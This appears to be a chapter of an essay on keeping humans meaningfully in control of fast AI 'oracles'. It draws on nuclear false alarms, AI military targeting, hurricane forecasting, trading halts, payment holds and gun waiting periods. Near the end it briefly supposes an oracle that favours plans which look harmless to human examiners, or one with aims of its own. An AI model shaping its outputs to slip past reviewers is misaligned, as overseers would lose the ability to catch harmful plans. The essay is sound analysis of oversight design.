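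Supporters of prompt launch argue that it deters an enemy who might otherwise hope to destroy the missiles on the ground. Critics respond that the time pressure could start a nuclear war by accident. According to the Congressional Research Service, they cite several false warnings. Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, weighs the fear of a false warning against the needs of deterrence.

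Earlier warnings can also be less certain. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes an American doctrine for warning forces within a region. The doctrine accepts that some warnings may be false in exchange for more time to raise the alert. The people who receive such a warning gain minutes, but they need some of that time to check whether it is true.

### Two false alarms

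On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a Soviet missile attack. The system was designed to pass such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memo to President Carter published by the National Security Archive. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

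Robert Gates, later the US defense secretary, wrote in a memoir quoted by Unredacted (2012) that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that some 250 missiles were on their way. By Gates's account, Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he chose to wait for another call confirming the launch and the targets. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Brzezinski learned the alarm was false just before he was due to telephone Carter.

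Six minutes after the forces went on alert, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. The warning came from a tape of a training exercise that a technician had put into a working NORAD computer. Brzezinski's hesitation was useful because an independent source, the satellites, was about to report. But the check took six minutes, and he thought Carter would have little more than that, at most, to decide. If the check had taken ten minutes, Carter might have had to decide on the false warning alone, even with the same hesitation.

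On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, responsible for passing signs of an American attack to his superiors. A malfunctioning satellite system reported one missile launch and then four more. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov suspected an error and still thought so as the new launches appeared, according to Physics Today. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* reports that he stayed calm for 25 minutes and told his superiors it was a false alarm.

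The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov paused despite protocol and pressure to act quickly. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. He compared the computer's answer with knowledge about the world that the computer did not use.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, so a different report might not have led to war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack, according to a Wikipedia passage reproduced by RallyPoint. Both stories are famous because the alarms were false. If the missiles had been real, the same hesitation by Brzezinski and Petrov would have used up the time for a response.

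Like an oracle, a warning system supplies an answer and leaves people to act on it. In 1979 and 1983, people had a few minutes to doubt the answer and some idea of what else to compare it with. If software had confirmed or rejected the 1979 warning in one minute instead of six, Carter's advisers would have had five more minutes. If it had instead used those minutes to prepare a recommended counterattack, they would have had a plan to approve but no better reason to believe the warning.

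### Twenty seconds per target

Commanders often decide how fast their own staff must work, though they cannot change how long a missile takes to arrive. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI-based system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone, and usually spent about "20 seconds" making sure each target was male before authorising a bombing.

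Fortune (2024) reported the claim that the system was right about 90% of the time. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it had recommended 37,000 people as targets. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes, and checking each target's sex would catch only those involving women.

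The army disputes nearly all of this. In a statement printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It denies using AI to identify militants. It also says analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

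*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the reported claims can't be fully assessed without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) judged that the Israeli army's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Opinio Juris finds that the officers and the army agree that a person looks at the machine's output before a strike, but they disagree about how much that person does. If the army had had enough analysts to investigate every name, Lavender could have been a sort of specialised search engine.

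Even before the war, an Israeli officer was calling for faster targeting. In a 2021 book, writing as "Brigadier General Y.S.", he argued for a machine that would generate thousands of targets and resolve a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them, according to the extract from +972 in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024). This is Gwern's argument about slow overseers applied to war. An army can keep a person in the process and still remove most of the bottleneck by giving that person only 20 seconds to approve each target.

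The United States has also sped up its targeting. Its main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). If 50 people each spent eight hours a day reviewing targets, they could give each one 24 minutes at the old rate but less than five at the new one. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO about an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Users of coding agents also came to approve nearly everything.

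In spring 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for such decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making them. Hegseth's assurance also doesn't show that the humans had time to disagree, a point witnesses made to Congress in September, as *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports.

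### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation described the causes to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

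The government wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. Some staff expected the software to flag out-of-date information, although the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

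The responsible command had a team that specialised in preventing civilian harm, which might have asked about the building. But the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one and did not involve it. The officials were not sure that a review by the team would have caught the error.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who said that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The analysts had missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti argues that an AI comparing satellite images, or even an ordinary internet search, could have prevented the strike.

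The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The school had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. If that note was the recognisable sign, the military had more than six years to correct the list. Haste in February removed one more chance to find a mistake that the military had already missed many times when working more slowly.

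A wrong entry can sit in a database for years without causing harm, but once a campaign begins, people have only minutes to catch it before the harm can no longer be stopped. Faster targeting shortens only this last stage, when somebody finally has a pressing reason to check the entry.

AI can also create a target that nobody has had time to examine beforehand. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm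 rose at the time, but the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so it is unclear whether the software caused the rise.

### An extra day before the storm

Hurricane forecasting is a case where a predictor gives people more time to act. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the gain, measured on storms from 2023 and 2024, applies to a storm's path, its strength and the extent of its winds. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, but that speed matters much less to people in a coastal town than the extra day of warning.

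Suppose a county needs 60 hours to evacuate, and its officials will not order people out until a forecast is as good as the older models' two-day forecasts. With the older models, they start 48 hours before landfall, which is 12 hours too late. With the new model, they can start 72 hours before landfall and finish with 12 hours to spare, even though the evacuation itself takes just as long.

Real storms suggest that the gain is useful. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that in October 2025 DeepMind's model made forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center unusually confident that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, about three days before it struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. A year later, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start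 that it would come ashore in the western Florida Panhandle, as it did. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (KJZZ, 2026) describes forecasters as impressed but uneasy, because they can't tell why the model is right.

The hurricane center's forecasters have not handed the decision to DeepMind's model. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, through September 6, the model had predicted the paths of 2026's storms up to 30% more accurately at five days than the center's official forecasts. But its forecasts can jump from one run to the next. The center deliberately gives up a little accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan a large evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model's errors were smaller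 overall, but its forecast shifted back and forth while the center's moved steadily towards the right track. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the track sooner.

Dan Brown, who runs the center's hurricane operations, told AFP that models can "wildly flip" between runs and that specialists decide which of them best captures a given storm (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). The specialists can wait six hours for the next run because the storm is still 72 hours or more away, whereas Brzezinski's hesitation took up most of the time he had.

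The advantage disappears when a storm changes faster than people can respond. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to the highest hurricane category within 24 hours off Mexico's Pacific coast. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that AI models lack detailed data about the inside of storms over the open ocean, and that unexpected strengthening like this can leave a community too little time to evacuate. A town that needs 60 hours to evacuate can't get everyone out if it learns of the danger 24 hours ahead, even if the forecast is perfect.

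The same oracle can therefore strengthen or weaken human execution as a safeguard, depending on when its answer arrives. Advice that comes well before the deadline gives people more time to compare it with other sources, wait for an update and still act. If the answer comes when there is only just time to carry it out, people can only obey it or miss the deadline, so human execution is a formality even if a person gives every order.

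### When waiting costs lives

Letting the machine act may seem better when people have no time to judge its answer. A ship's crew can't deliberate about a missile that will hit in 20 seconds. In battle, as Lyngaas explains, whoever observes, decides and acts first has an advantage, so a slow army may lose more soldiers. Removing a person who approves each target in 20 seconds would probably remove very little scrutiny.

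A rough comparison shows when a check is worth the delay:

e × d × H > (1 − e) × W

Here e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, H is the harm from acting on wrong advice, and W is the harm from waiting when the advice is right. Suppose an AI identifies a rocket crew, 10% of such identifications are wrong, and a ten-minute check catches half the errors. If a mistaken strike kills eight civilians, checking saves 0.4 lives on average. If the delay causes an average of 0.2 deaths when the crew is real, checking loses 0.18 lives on average, which is less than it saves, so it is worthwhile. If the delay causes two deaths, the average loss rises to 1.8 lives and the commander should act at once.

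This supports automatic action in some emergencies. Japanese railways brake trains automatically when sensors detect an earthquake. Waiting for a driver to react could kill many people, while a false alarm only delays some passengers. In nuclear war, H is so large that even a small chance of discovering a false alarm justifies waiting several minutes. Supporters of prompt launch would answer that W is also enormous if waiting means losing the land-based missiles. But American submarines at sea could still retaliate, which makes W smaller.

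The values of e and d are also hardest to know in new situations, where a machine is most likely to meet something its designers did not foresee. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that the faster connected systems operate, the harder it is for people to detect errors and correct course, and that autonomous weapons can't recognise "the value of hesitation". She describes a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it capsized a tugboat. In November 1979, an automatic response would have treated a training tape as an attack.

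Even when incoming missiles are a real threat, the fastest response may not be the safest. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

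The commander in the rocket example had to choose between a ten-minute check and an immediate strike because the target had only just appeared. The site in Minab was a fixed building, so it could have been checked weeks or years before the campaign without losing lives or surprise, and W was close to zero until the government set its deadline. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Software that compared the listed site with new satellite images every month from the start of 2018 would have had nearly 100 chances to detect the school before the deadline was set.

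## Delays imposed by rule

Where people would otherwise act at once, a rule can make them wait. Stock exchanges halt trading, banks hold suspicious transfers, and some American states make buyers wait several days for a handgun. A wait of length w moves the point of no return later by w, so:

new time margin = old time margin + w

A delay imposed by rule works only if a recognisable sign of harm comes before the wait. If the harm shows only once a program is running, starting the program later gives people no extra time to stop it.

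### Pauses in trading

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On three of those days the index closed below the level that triggered the halt, and on March 16 it closed 12% down. The halts gave investors time to think, but the bad news was still there when trading resumed. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash did more good because much of that fall came from programs reacting to each other.

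A trading halt can also make a fall in share prices worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell past both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the rule. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and after China's first halt they knew the second was only two percentage points away. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, analyses this "magnet effect" mathematically. An American industry group looked for the effect in the March 2020 trading and did not find it.

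Some exchanges impose much shorter delays, known as speed bumps. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. That is too short for a person to act, but it lets IEX's software update the prices of waiting orders before a faster trader exploits an old price. A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, delayed most orders by a few thousandths of a second but let some traders avoid the wait. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that the exempt traders gained, while trading costs rose across the market.

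### Holds on payments

Much like people carrying out the plan of an oracle with aims of its own, most scam victims take the harmful step themselves because they believe a false explanation of it. In Singapore, victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (HM Treasury, 2024) have let them hold it until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. The bank may delay the payment only for as long as it needs to make enquiries. It must tell the customer why the payment is late and cover any resulting interest or charges. The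 rule therefore allows a delay only after someone has noticed a sign of fraud.

Singapore's main retail banks instead decide which transfers to stop or delay by the amount withdrawn. The rule took effect in October 2025 and covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). After a hold, the money goes out automatically unless the customer cancels. The association calls the wait a "cognitive break" because it relies on victims to think again.

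Other waits in Singapore target thieves who have got into an account. Banks must restrict some activities for 12 hours after someone activates a digital security token, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank DBS also delays transfers to newly added payees and alerts the customer during the wait. The alert matters as much as the delay, because the account's owner may not otherwise know that anything is happening.

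Scam losses in Singapore fell 17.9%, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. Cases involving at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all cases, a pattern that a hold on large withdrawals might produce. But nobody can tell from these totals how much the hold contributed, because losses were already falling before it began and the police credit many other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

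The breakdown by type of scam is more informative. Losses to phishing, in which thieves trick people into revealing passwords or card details, fell by 68%, and losses to fake government officials, who often frighten people into paying, fell by 32%. Losses to investment scams, in which fraudsters may build trust over a long period, fell by only 5%, and losses from fake business emails nearly tripled. An employee who pays a false invoice may not suspect anything until the real supplier complains about a late payment, and a day's wait won't change that. Job scams fit the pattern less well. They also build trust gradually, but losses to them fell by 45%.

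UK figures appear to conflict on scams in which people authorise the payment themselves. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that losses rose from £484.0 million in 2024 to £576.4 million in 2025. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower after the rules changed in October 2024 than in 2023. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier counts it when the payment happens. Investment scams can take an average of 18 months to come to light, so many cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rules changed. UK Finance objects that Frontier's method misses long-running scams that victims have not yet reported.

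Even if Frontier Economics is right about the fall, it is little evidence of the delay's effect. A rule requiring banks to reimburse most victims began in the same month, and Frontier attributes much of the fall to that rule. Its evaluation did not cover the power to delay payments. Banks did tell Frontier that they had added payment holds, among other controls, partly because they now had to pay for more of the losses, which gives them a reason to use delays well.

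In Britain, losses to impersonation scams fell to a record low in 2025, while investment and romance scams reached record highs. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average. If a bank holds the third payment and calls the victim, who may have trusted the scammer for months, the victim may confirm the payment.

A person who is not under the fraudster's influence may do better. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their bank for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A bank employee called the police, who arrested the two roofers. The trip to the branch took little time, but it meant that someone who had not heard the roofers' story saw the payment request.

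### Waiting periods for guns

Waiting periods for gun purchases are based on the idea that some people who want a gun in a moment of anger or despair will no longer want to use it a few days later. Researchers have estimated the effect of these laws by comparing American states that changed them at different times.

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) used data from 1970 to 2014 and found that waiting periods for gun purchases reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied changes in the existence and length of these delays. They found 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides, no clear rise in suicides by other means, and no clear change in homicides.

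Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook (2000) had earlier studied the Brady Act, a federal law that from 1994 required background checks and, at first, a wait of up to five days. They compared 32 states that had to change their practice with 18 that already had similar laws. Gun suicides among people aged 55 or older fell by about 6%, but homicides and overall suicides did not clearly change. Christoph Koenig and David Schindler later studied the surge in demand for handguns that began in late 2012. States with purchase delays had smaller increases in sales and slightly lower homicide rates than states without them, and the difference in homicides seemed to come mostly from impulsive assaults and domestic violence.

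The evidence is therefore stronger for suicide than for homicide. A state that adopts a waiting period may change other things at the same time, which makes the larger estimates less certain. People who already own a gun don't have to wait.

Some people also still have the same intention when the wait ends. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (1999) followed more than 200,000 people who bought handguns in California in 1991, when the state made buyers wait 15 days. In the first week after purchase, the buyers' rate of gun suicide was 57 times that of the general population.

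### Two people for one act

A two-person rule gives another person the chance to refuse, which may take only a moment. At American missile bases, two officers have to turn launch switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. This makes it harder for an officer to launch a missile alone, but unauthorised launches are so rare that nobody can calculate how many the rule has prevented.

Airlines tried a similar rule after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit in March 2015 and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had about ten minutes and knew something was wrong, but could not get through the door. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it had not made flights safer and that opening the door more often created new risks.

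There is better evidence from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a medicine. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. When the rules required two nurses, the second checked fully independently only about 1% of the time. Usually the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Errors were not significantly less common after these shared checks than when one nurse checked alone. The signers at Bybit, similarly, all saw the same false description.

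### Mistakes, impulses and determined planners

Delays might work best on mistakes and impulses, and worst on people who have planned the harm and can wait. The gun studies support this for impulses. A buyer's mood can change during the wait, so the delay may help even if nobody reviews the purchase.

Delays help with mistakes because people want to find them, but somebody still has to compare the work with an independent source. Knight Capital had days to find its faulty installation, but nobody checked it.

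Whether a delay stops a determined planner depends less on the planner's determination than on whether the deception lasts longer than the wait, and whether anyone tests it in the meantime. A thief with a stolen password may have prepared for months but needs to empty the account before its owner notices, so a 24-hour hold and an alert can ruin the plan. A fraudster who has convinced someone that an investment is genuine can usually wait another day.

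### Making people wait for an oracle's answer

Suppose a law required the company running an oracle to hold every plan for three days before giving it to the user. A harmful program would be just as harmful on the third day as on the first. The gun studies therefore say little about such a rule, except for users who ask while angry or in despair. For other users, the rule prevents harm only if:

chance of stopping the plan = chance that someone examines it × chance that the examiner recognises the harm and stops it

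A mandatory wait achieves nothing if nobody examines the plan, even if the wait lasts three months. If examiners properly check one plan in ten and stop half the harmful plans they check, the rule stops 5% of harmful plans. Examining every plan for an hour, with the same success rate, would stop 50% with a much shorter wait.

The examiner should read the plan before the oracle's explanation of it, so as to judge it independently, as the second nurse should when checking the dose. If the user may want to cause harm, the examiner must also be someone the user doesn't control. Even then, an oracle that ranks plans by their chance of success would tend to favour those that look harmless to examiners.

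### Limiting what one act can start

A different rule limits the amount of harm that can follow from a single human act. This deals directly with released processes. A program can still run at machine speed, but it has to stop when it reaches the limit, and a person has to act again before it can continue. The most it can do is then:

maximum harm = limit per act × number of acts before someone stops the plan

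The calculation no longer depends on the program's speed. Citigroup had a limit of this kind on its New York desk but not on its London desk.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company asks an oracle for a program to pay its suppliers. An error in the program would send £10 million to the wrong accounts, at £1 million a minute. Staff need 30 minutes to notice the first wrong payment and stop the program. A reviewer who reads the code beforehand has a 60% chance of finding the error and preventing the whole loss. The limit lets one human act release at most £500,000, and the company allows one such act an hour.

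| Rule | Average loss | Delay to the last payment if the program is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10 million | None |
| 24-hour wait, nobody reads the code | £10 million | 24 hours |
| 24-hour wait, a reviewer reads the code | £4 million | 24 hours |
| £500,000 limit per act | £500,000 | About 19 hours |
| Limit, wait and reviewer | £200,000 | About 43 hours |

Without a limit, all the money leaves in ten minutes, long before staff can respond. With a limit, the program sends the first £500,000 in 30 seconds but then has to wait, and staff notice the error before the next release. If they took two and a half hours to notice it, three batches would leave and the company would lose £1.5 million.

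The limit can also help against someone who intends harm. A dishonest employee could keep releasing batches, but would need 19 hours to send everything. If a colleague noticed after four and a half hours, the company would lose £2.5 million. But twenty dishonest employees could each release a batch at once, unless the limit applied to the company's total. Singapore's banks guard against a simpler version of this by adding up all withdrawals from an account over 24 hours, so splitting a large transfer into small ones doesn't avoid the hold.

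A limit works best when harm grows with quantity, as it does with money, messages or computers reached. It does little when the first act may do nearly all the damage, as with publishing a weapon recipe, so such an act needs to be reviewed beforehand.

### Costs, displacement and attackers who don't wait

Delays also slow down people who are doing nothing wrong. When the UK proposed its payment rule, officials estimated that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments would raise a possible fraud alert, or between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The committee, which reviews such estimates, rated the government's plan for monitoring the results weak. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*, a payments executive warned that consumers would lose out most. However,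 the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) found that consumers would accept slightly slower payments in return for safety.

Exempting some payments reduces this disruption but can give scammers ways around the delay. Singapore's banks let regular bill payments through and allow customers to release an urgent transfer by verifying it. One customer asked them to also exempt transfers between a person's own accounts. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) replied in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* that scammers sometimes move money through a victim's own accounts before taking it, and that a bank can't confirm who owns an account elsewhere.

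People may also avoid a delay by using transactions it does not cover, which can remove part of the rule's benefit. The Singapore hold does not cover cash withdrawals, and scammers there still collect cash, gold and luxury watches from victims in person. In the UK, losses to scams involving international payments, which the reimbursement rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier thought the rule had probably caused some of that increase, but the £39 million rise was smaller than the £73 million annual fall in the scams it measured.

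Displacement could be more serious for oracles. A fraudster who switches to cash has to send someone to collect it, but a user who doesn't want to wait for an answer may only have to download a model that answers immediately. A limit at the bank or laboratory supplier would still apply, because that user eventually needs money or materials whichever model wrote the plan. Such a limit would also affect competing AI companies' users equally, whereas a company that makes its own users wait may lose them to a rival.

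The hardest objection to answer is that a required delay also holds up defenders. In 2015 Carol Bowne, a New Jersey woman who had a restraining order against a former boyfriend, was waiting for a gun permit when he stabbed her to death with a knife, for which he needed no permit. Similarly, if a security team had to wait three days to use an oracle's fix for a software flaw, an attacker with an unrestricted model could break in on the first day.

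A rule could require a delay before starting something but let people stop it immediately. A security team could disconnect a computer or block a payment at once if it could undo the step later, but would need a second person's approval for a change that might do lasting damage. Urgent fixes could go to a reviewer who is always on duty instead of waiting a fixed number of days. The team could also install a fix on ten computers first, then on the other 10,000 an hour later if nothing went wrong. The other computers would remain exposed for that hour, but a faulty fix would disable only ten.
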